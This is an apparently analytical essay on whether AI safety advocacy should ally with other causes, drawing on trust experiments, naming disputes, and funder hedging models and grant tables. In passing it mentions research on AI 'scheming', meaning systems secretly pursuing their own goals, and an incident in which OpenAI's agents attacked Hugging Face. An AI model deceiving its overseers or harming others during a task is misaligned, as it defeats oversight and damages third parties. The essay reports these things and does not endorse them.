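In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 American adults to read a short biography and one Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by a member of the team for The Conversation, describes the design. The post came in six versions, from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or call for lower emissions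 from coal plants without losing credibility. People trusted him less only when he called for building nuclear power plants.

If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people. An experiment of that size would miss a credibility loss of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) almost half the time. So the result rules out a large loss for most kinds of advocacy, but not a small one. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to say anything without considering the repercussions.

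Endorsing a candidate had a much larger effect. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. A 0.85 reduction means that about 80% of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement trusted the journal's knowledge more than the average Trump supporter who had.

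Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were also less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles when Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants (about 23% did, compared with 37% in the control group). Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose only slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations on knowledge and by a statistically insignificant amount on impartiality. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, so *Nature* would have lost a lot of trust among Trump supporters and gained almost nothing.

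Zhang also found some support for the essay's idea that a movement shares its credibility. Trump supporters' trust in the knowledge of American scientists in general fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust in those scientists' impartiality fell by 0.16. These effects were 15% to 25% as large as the damage to *Nature* itself, and Zhang cautions that a less famous journal might not have caused them. The public may take a few very prominent figures to represent the whole field of AI safety, so the warning about shared credibility probably applies more to them than to a junior researcher.

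The endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had. A campaign group that everyone already considers political may therefore lose less trust by taking sides than a technical institute with a neutral reputation. Zhang also showed participants a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and the endorsement had no significant effect on whether they believed it. But most Americans had already made up their minds about the climate, whereas many know little about AI risk and may rely more on whether they trust the speaker. Zhang measured everything in one session, so the study doesn't show how long the loss of trust lasts.

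The closest test of hobby politics comes from Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*. They examined Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality. Only 7% of other American users had. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts adapted from real ones. Compared with a politically neutral scientist, these were the average losses:

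| Scientist's apparent politics | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Not visible in the averages is that Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. A safety group that wants to persuade Republicans might therefore do better with a conservative spokesperson than with one who has no visible politics, which again supports looking for champions on both sides.

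In another test, with economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that just sharing research on a politically charged subject reduced trust among people who disliked its implications. Political positions that a safety group's work depends on can therefore reduce its credibility too, but unlike unrelated positions, they bring the group some benefit.

The results of these experiments are fairly compatible. Zhang uses Donner's scale, which runs from reporting facts to promoting particular political tactics, and places a policy recommendation below an electoral endorsement. An AI researcher probably risks little credibility by recommending safety tests but a lot by endorsing a presidential candidate. A ban on building data centres may be closer to Wilson's example of nuclear plants, since it is a specific policy within the expert's field that still divides the audience. But nobody in these experiments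 rated AI safety advocates, many of whom lack the prestige of a university scientist.

### Whether a wider meaning of "safety" makes it partisan

A field can also take on a second cause by broadening what its name covers. Yudkowsky told Albergotti in 2024 that he wanted separate names for work on extinction and work on biased lending, because people usually think better about different problems when they keep them apart. He also said that most people who worked on AI bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening the name to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

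The political worry was that "safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and critics blamed safety work. Someone who attended a federal advisory committee's discussion told Albergotti that the wide definition mixed content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing bioweapons, which isn't. Albergotti compared the wide definition to making America's workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Nelson replied that many of the wider issues, such as fraud against the elderly and children's mental health, had some support from both parties.

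Later events partly support the worry. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or free speech. Four months later the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But a narrower definition of safety might not have saved the name. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He was objecting to regulation that would slow the industry, and many people worried about extinction want that kind of regulation.

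### Weak statistics about data centres

Coalitions also tempt people to repeat an ally's bad numbers. Masley worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting claims about AI's environmental effects, such as the idea that each prompt uses a bottle of water. People often ask him why he doesn't go along with these claims, since they make the public angry at AI companies.

His main answer is that AI safety depends on trust more than most causes do. Its central claims sound like science fiction, and most listeners can't check them. If safety advocates use statistics they know are misleading, people have good reason to think the claims about extinction are a trick too.

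A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one bad statistic could cost. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a group is careful with facts. A careful group has a 5% chance of publishing a misleading figure, and a careless one has a 50% chance. After the listener catches one:

P(careful | misleading figure) = (0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

The group's reputation falls from 80% to 29%, which makes its extinction warning less credible too. A group whose claims anyone could verify would suffer less.

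Masley also suggests that recruits attracted by lazy arguments may be lazy thinkers, in a field that depends on careful judgement. He argues that the water argument can make people take AI less seriously, because those who believe that a prompt is a terrible waste of energy find it hard to believe that the system answering it is powerful. And voters may come to see a ban on data centres as the tough position and regulation of the models as the soft one, so a politician could support a moratorium, take the credit and ignore frontier AI. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by only five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere.

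Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false statistics, so he is warning against a temptation more than a common practice. He is also unsure about the backlash as a whole, and says a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. His claim that most communities would accept data centres if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits is more debatable than his corrections about water, because residents can reasonably dislike noise or industrial buildings however much tax revenue a data centre brings in. A safety group that used accurate figures could join those residents in opposing data centres and still follow his advice about honesty.

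### The cost of standing apart

A movement that avoids other causes can also cut itself off from people who would notice its mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities. They had some good reasons. Many academics long considered the subject fringe, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

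As a result, funders, researchers and company staff often know each other well. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer was criticising the network that pays for it. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

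Researchers in such a network can mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Some recent work studies "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. Critics compare it to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language read too much into the apes' signs. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods. Transformer also notes that academic training and peer review, despite their faults, help scientists earn the public trust that AI safety researchers can't take for granted.

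Most of this evidence comes from interviews and examples, and Transformer doesn't show that the field's papers contain more errors than academic ones. Insularity is also different from decoupling, since a researcher who studies only deception in AI models can send every paper to hostile reviewers, and a group that campaigns on AI, housing and the climate can still hire only its friends. The obvious remedy is more outside criticism, from academics and from people who reject the field's assumptions, and this doesn't require a second cause.

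### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Standing apart from the left and from universities looks worse if the field stays close to AI companies. Transformer accuses the companies of "safety-washing". On this view, AI executives are cleverer than the tobacco companies that denied cigarettes cause cancer. They warn that their products could cause extinction, which also advertises how powerful the products are, and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them before someone worse does.

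The charge fits the message "this is dangerous, so let us build it first", but not "this is dangerous, so stop", because stopping would cost the companies a fortune. Several large AI companies opposed California's 2024 frontier safety bill, which is hard to explain if they find talk of catastrophe so useful. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The companies apparently prefer vague warnings to specific ones.

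Safety groups can therefore weaken the charge by pairing every warning with a demand that companies would dislike, and by disclosing who funds them. Joining other causes would do neither. A group could campaign on climate change and still depend on donors with money in AI companies.

### What a narrow message has won

ControlAI has tested a narrow message on politicians. At least 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which is impressive for a subject that many people considered fringe until recently. Their support shows that a group can talk to politicians about extinction without first talking about jobs or water.

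However, it is easy to read too much into this number. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords about 800, so 100 supporters are at most about 7% of Parliament, and some of them sit in the devolved legislatures instead. A backbencher also risks very little by supporting a statement. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before most of these parliamentarians signed, and has yet to pass them. ControlAI has gained access to politicians and helped to make the subject respectable, but its campaign has not yet led to a law.

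Open letters, including *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), are even weaker evidence. A letter can show politicians that concern is widespread, but signing one doesn't commit anyone to vote for or fund anything. No major laboratory paused in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023.

California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks is better evidence, because it does little except put legal duties on frontier developers. But not all of its supporters worried about extinction. The actors' union had backed the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so even a narrow demand can attract allies who want it for other reasons.

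## How funders can hedge between the two

A foundation can pay for both kinds of work at once, whereas a campaign group has to choose a message and allies. A funder who thinks decoupling is probably right may still want to support some coupled work. The best decoupled projects usually get funded first, so each further dollar for decoupled work does less good. The funder could also be wrong about what makes AI dangerous or when it will become dangerous, since forecasts range from 2028 to 2050. With a small grant, the funder can also test whether coupled work succeeds before deciding on a large one.

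### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, faced a larger version of this choice when dividing its money among global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained its approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, whether about facts, morality or how to act under uncertainty, that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind every worldview it found highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal amounts.

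Karnofsky took seriously the objection that an impartial funder should simply maximise expected value. GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, estimated at the time that malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's own figures implied that campaigns against cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns therefore did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't suffer in any way that matters. Even a 1% chance that hens matter that much would make the campaigns 100 times as good as nets on average. A foundation that achieves nothing suffers no extra penalty, unlike an investor who is ruined by losing everything, so it should be willing to take the risk.

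Karnofsky's main reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among ten worldviews, and $10 million does five units of good when spent on the best worldview and one unit when spent on any of the others. Giving all $100 million to the best would do 10 units of good, while spreading it evenly would do 14, so diversifying maximises expected value. Concentrating would do more good only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, and Karnofsky accepted that a difference of several orders of magnitude would outweigh diminishing returns. Nobody has shown a difference that large between coupled and decoupled AI safety work.

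He also argued on ethical grounds that people with different values, negotiating before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should put some of it into everyone's causes. This argument is less relevant to AI safety, because most of the dispute over coupling is about what would work. It applies better to someone who wants wild ecosystems protected for their own sake, even if that does nothing to make AI safer.

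Karnofsky also expected a foundation to look more trustworthy if it funded familiar causes too, because journalists could see the pattern behind its stranger choices. This seems to contradict the worry that a second cause makes an organization or person less credible. Both could be true, because people see a foundation that buys malaria nets as generous but an AI expert who campaigns on zoning as distracted.

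### Splitting the money

A simple model shows how large a hedge might be. All the numbers are invented. Let d be the share of money for decoupled work and c = 1 − d the share for coupled work. The funder thinks there is a 70% chance that decoupling is the right approach and a 30% chance that coupling is, and money does good only if it backs the right one. Returns diminish with the square root, so four times the money does twice the good:

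expected value = 0.7√d + 0.3√c

The best split is the point at which an extra dollar would do equally much good on either side. Since the slope of √x is 1/(2√x), this means:

0.7/(2√d) = 0.3/(2√c), so c/d = (0.3/0.7)² = 9/49

Decoupled work therefore gets 49/58 of the money (about 84%), and coupled work gets 9/58 (about 16%). The expected value of this split is 0.76, compared with 0.71 for an equal split and 0.70 for funding only decoupled work.

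The best coupled share depends on how quickly returns diminish. If ten times the money does only twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, the square root becomes a power of about 0.3 and the share rises to 23%. If returns didn't diminish at all, the funder should give everything to decoupled work.

These shares make most sense for the field as a whole. Suppose other funders already spend $260 million on decoupled work and $40 million on coupled work, and a new funder has $10 million. The best split of the combined $310 million puts about $48 million into coupled work, so the new funder should give $8 million to coupled work and $2 million to decoupled work, even though it thinks decoupling is more likely to be right. If the others spent $60 million on coupled work, it should give all $10 million to decoupled work. Karnofsky likewise thought that someone giving $100,000 a year had no reason to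 diversify.

Funders can only do this calculation if they know one another's plans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes a new platform on which each funder draws a curve showing how much it values further money for each organisation. The funders then take turns giving to whatever they value most, and those who favour the same organisation share the cost. The first round was to involve about $20 million. Mowshowitz is one of the platform's paid evaluators, so he is not a neutral judge of how well it works.

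### When one kind of work affects the other

So far the model assumes that coupled and decoupled work don't affect each other. But a clumsy coalition campaign might make legislators distrust safety researchers who had nothing to do with it. Suppose this harm is 0.5c:

expected value = 0.7√d + 0.3√c − 0.5c

At the best split, the gain from an extra dollar of coupled work has to cover the lost decoupled work as well as the harm:

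0.15/√c = 0.35/√(1 − c) + 0.5

This equation has no simple solution, but its two sides are equal, at about 0.86, when c is just over 3%. A funder who kept the coupled share at 16% would get a value of 0.68, which is worse than funding no coupled work.

The two kinds of work could also need each other. Researchers might invent a good test for dangerous models that no company uses until a coalition with unions wins a law requiring it, and the coalition would have nothing to demand without the test. One way to write this is:

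value = d^0.7 × c^0.3

The 0.7 and 0.3 now measure how much each kind of work contributes, rather than the chance that it is right. The total is zero if either share is zero. The logarithm of the total is 0.7 ln d + 0.3 ln c, which is highest when 0.7/d = 0.3/c, so the best coupled share is 30%.

| Assumption | Best coupled share | Confidence in decoupling that would give about the same share in the basic model |
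|---|---|---|
| The two don't affect each other | 16% | 70% |
| Coupled work harms the rest | 3% | 85% |
| Each needs the other | 30% | 60% |

With these numbers, whether the two kinds of work help or harm each other matters as much as a 10 or 15 percentage point change in the odds. A board could debate at length whether coupling is right and still choose a bad split because it never asked how its grantees affect one another.

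The three formulas probably suit different activities. Research is closest to the basic model, because a study of AI and unemployment is unlikely to damage the reputation of an interpretability laboratory. The experiments on political endorsements suggest that public campaigns carry the most risk of interference. Legislation often needs both technical proposals and allies' votes.

Decoupled spending can also do harm. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warns that political spending on AI safety will galvanise opponents and raise suspicion if it is too narrow and visible. He says Washington has only a handful of advocacy organisations in the field, and he wants a portfolio of groups that can reach candidates of every kind. If decoupled spending did as much harm per dollar as coupled spending, the total harm would be 0.5c + 0.5d, which is 0.5 however the money is split, so the best coupled share would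 return to 16%.

The square root unrealistically makes the first dollar of coupled work extremely valuable, so the best share never falls to zero however much harm the work does. Real programmes have fixed costs, and Karnofsky thought a cause needed one full-time staff member and part of the time of one to three others. For a funder with $10 million, a 3% share is $300,000, which would barely pay for the people choosing the grants. Such a funder would do better to skip coupled work or give the money to someone who already runs a programme.

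### Grants that help on either view

Some projects are useful whether or not AI safety work should be linked to wider problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigation was useful both to people who study how models misbehave and to people who want to hold companies accountable for the damage they do. Whistleblower protections and technical staff for regulators have the same advantage.

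A project like this doesn't have to be the best choice on either view. Suppose it does 60% as much good as specialised work would if the funder had guessed right, but does so whichever view is correct. Give it a share b of the budget:

expected value = 0.7√d + 0.3√c + 0.6√b

The best shares are proportional to the squares of the three weights, which are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.36. So 52% goes to decoupled work, 10% to coupled work and 38% to projects that help either way. Those last projects are probably the easiest part of a hedge to defend to a divided board.

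### Small tests and when to stop

A funder can also pay to reduce its uncertainty. In the basic model, suppose a test identifies the right view 80% of the time. A result in favour of decoupling would raise the funder's confidence in it from 70% to 90%, and the best share of the budget for coupled work would fall to about 1%. A result in favour of coupling would lower that confidence to 37%, and the best share for coupled work would rise to about 75%. Before counting the cost of the test, the funder would do 10% more good on average with it than without it. The funder could spend up to 18% of its budget on the test and still do more good than without it.

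Useful experiments can be cheap, although no single one could settle so broad a question with 80% accuracy. In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to test messages about AI in Britain and the United States, interview movement leaders and study earlier campaigns against technologies. For $25,000, it would have run the core experiments in one country, with about 1,500 people. The lab had raised around $240,000 over the previous year for all its work, which also covers climate and animal campaigns. Its funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which works on poverty in Britain. Climate and social-justice funders were therefore helping to support an organisation that does research for AI safety campaigners, although the proposal doesn't show that those funders chose the AI project.

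The lab admitted that its messages might work in a survey but fail outside it, and that politics might move faster than its research. It argued that even incomplete findings would be valuable, but did not say what result would be a reason to give up, so a funder would have to set that condition.

For example, a funder could pay for one local campaign about data centres and, three months later, ask its recruits to write to a legislator about a frontier AI bill. The rough calculation from Social Change Lab's index suggested that an environmental message would match an extinction message if about 11% of its recruits later acted for frontier rules. With 300 recruits, the margin of error around 11% is about 3.5 percentage points. The funder could therefore agree to stop if fewer than 7% write, expand the campaign if more than 15% do, and repeat the test once if the result falls in between. It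 should put these rules in writing before the campaign starts, because afterwards both the grantee and the staff who chose it will want to continue.

Larger shifts of money need conditions too. These are some that a funder could adopt:

- If allies refuse a company's offer of a separate deal and keep the safety tests in their bill, increase funding for coalitions.
- If trust in AI safety experts falls among one party's voters after a joint campaign, pause coupled campaigns but keep paying for coupled research.
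- If forecasts of dangerous AI move several years later, put more into institutional reforms that take a decade.
- If strong technical proposals are failing for lack of money, move money back to decoupled work.

A funder that starts with small grants in a field keeps the option of expanding there. Karnofsky valued having staff and grantees in several fields partly because a foundation might change its mind within ten years and want to move quickly. EA Funds similarly says that the established organisations that receive large grants exist only because someone gave them small grants first.

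### Keeping grantees apart

If campaigns that link AI safety to wider social and ecological problems threaten the reputation of technical research, a funder can pay separate organisations to do the campaigning and the research, each with its own name, staff, board and spokespeople. That lets the campaign group march with unions while the research institute endorses no candidates.

Suppose this separation reduces the harm in the model from 0.5c to 0.2c. The best coupled share rises from 3% to about 7%. The funder might be tempted to hide its involvement and reduce the harm further, to 0.1c. But if someone found out, critics could complain about secrecy as well as politics, and the harm might be 1.0c. With a chance q of exposure:

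expected harm per unit of c = 0.1(1 − q) + 1.0q

This exceeds 0.2 once q, the chance of exposure, is above one in nine. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, so their chance of exposure is much higher than that. They should name the common funder from the start.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and towards rules that suited leading AI companies. Horizon was a separate organisation with its own name, but the article presented it as part of one billionaire's network.

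Separation can fail for reasons other than a shared funder. If the research institute and the campaign group support the same bill, opponents will treat them as partners even if they are formally separate. Separation can also stop the two from complementing each other, because a campaign group that never talks to the researchers may demand a test that doesn't work. They can openly exchange technical advice without sharing a brand, but that brings back some of the association that separation was meant to avoid.

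More donors would make the separation more real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offers some of its money as matching pledges, which a group can claim only by raising money elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* notes that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. A foundation may therefore be unable to fund the most political part of a hedge.

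### What funders pay for now

To compare funders, the table below classifies their grants as decoupled, coupled or separate. A grant is decoupled if its stated purpose is to make AI systems safer or govern their dangers, with no mention of a wider problem. It is coupled if it links AI's dangers to another social or ecological problem, such as jobs, poverty or climate change. It is separate if it addresses another problem and doesn't deal with AI's dangers. The table classifies general-support grants by the recipient's main work.

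| Funder | Grant or programme | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36 million | Decoupled |
| Coefficient Giving | Global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI | $10–30 million | Coupled |
| Coefficient Giving | Charities recommended by GiveWell, 2026 | $1 billion | Separate |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR, 2025 | $548,000 | Decoupled |
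| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI & Democracy Foundation, 2025 | $195,000 | Coupled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Climate change round, 2026 | $2–4 million | Separate |
| Future of Life Institute | Postdoctoral fellowships | $80,000 a year each | Decoupled |
| Future of Life Institute | Research on AI and the UN development goals, 2024 | About $15,000 each | Coupled |
| Humanity AI | AI Now Institute, 2026 | $500,000 | Coupled |

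Coefficient Giving spreads very large sums across different causes but does little to link them. It directs most of the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple have given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. EA Funds reports that in 2026 Coefficient raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, in what it called a one-off surge. Coefficient funds both malaria nets and AI research without connecting the two, which shows that a foundation can hold several worldviews while keeping AI safety separate.

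Most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money goes to work that is kept separate from wider social and ecological problems. Stan (2026) reports its grant to Redwood in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives, with up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

The coupled programme is newer. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, but not for projects that only build AI tools for health. Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) lists technical help for emerging economies facing labour-market disruption as one example of the work it covers. Even at its upper limit of $30 million, the programme is smaller than the grant to Redwood.

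The Survival and Flourishing Fund hedges by splitting the people who judge applications into separate groups. In 2024 it created a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. Its *S-Process Tracks* explains that a search for bipartisan consensus can neglect values championed mostly by the left or mostly by the right. Evaluators draw curves showing the value of giving each applicant more money, so the process follows the same logic as the model above.

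In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators, including Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar on the Fairness Track, recommended a total of $34.3 million in funding. Separate budgets mattered for some applicants. The Fairness Track supplied all $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which would have received nothing under a simulated average of all twelve evaluators. A funder that averages its advisers' opinions before allocating money may never support a view that only a few of them hold.

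However, readers can infer little about a grant's purpose from its track. The Freedom Track recommended nearly all of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is best known for warning of human extinction from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially. The Freedom Track recommended $14 million, against a planned $2–4 million, and the Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

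In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a climate round with its own evaluators and a planned budget of $2–4 million, about a tenth of the year's planned total. The fund called AI's present environmental impact "tiny on a global scale" and welcomed projects on carbon capture or ecosystems that had nothing to do with AI. The round adds a second cause for the funder but places no requirements on the AI safety groups that Tallinn also supports.

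The Future of Life Institute mixes the two approaches more closely, because it campaigns under its own name as well as making grants. Its decoupled fellowships and its funding for mobilising trade unions also share that name, so a failed campaign could affect how people see the research.

The foundations behind Humanity AI start from social problems. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative on work, democracy, education, security and the arts, backed by ten foundations including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the initiative gave $8 million to 12 organisations in its first pooled grants and set aside $10 million for an open call. AI Now received $500,000 for work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government.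 DAIR, whose researchers criticised the 2023 pause letter, received the same amount.

None of the stated purposes of those first grants mentions extinction or loss of human control. The AI Now grant is coupled if "AI safety" covers all serious harm from AI, but someone who uses the term only for catastrophe would call it separate. Under the broad definition, Humanity AI adds roughly $100 million a year to coupled work, so a new funder has less reason to add more. Under the narrow one, very little funding so far goes to work that links catastrophic risk to other problems, so the case for a first few experiments is stronger.

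### When every funder depends on AI

Separate funders can still run short at the same time if their money depends on the same AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that the estimate depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, belongs to a non-profit vehicle that will return any large gains to charity.

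In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had asked Claude, which put the chance at 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money tied to AI, as the companies' employees certainly do. Work far from AI safety is also partly exposed to such a fall. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, Against Malaria Foundation (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has promised future equity to pay for malaria nets.

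Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is a fair point about urgent technical work, which could wait in that case. If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably rise just as the research becomes most pressing.

Slow, coupled work, such as reforming labour law or political institutions, is most valuable if dangerous AI arrives late. But that is also when AI shares are most likely to collapse, and the funding for those reforms could collapse with them. A funder who supports coupled work as insurance against long timelines should therefore pay for it from assets that don't depend on AI, or commit the money before a crash.
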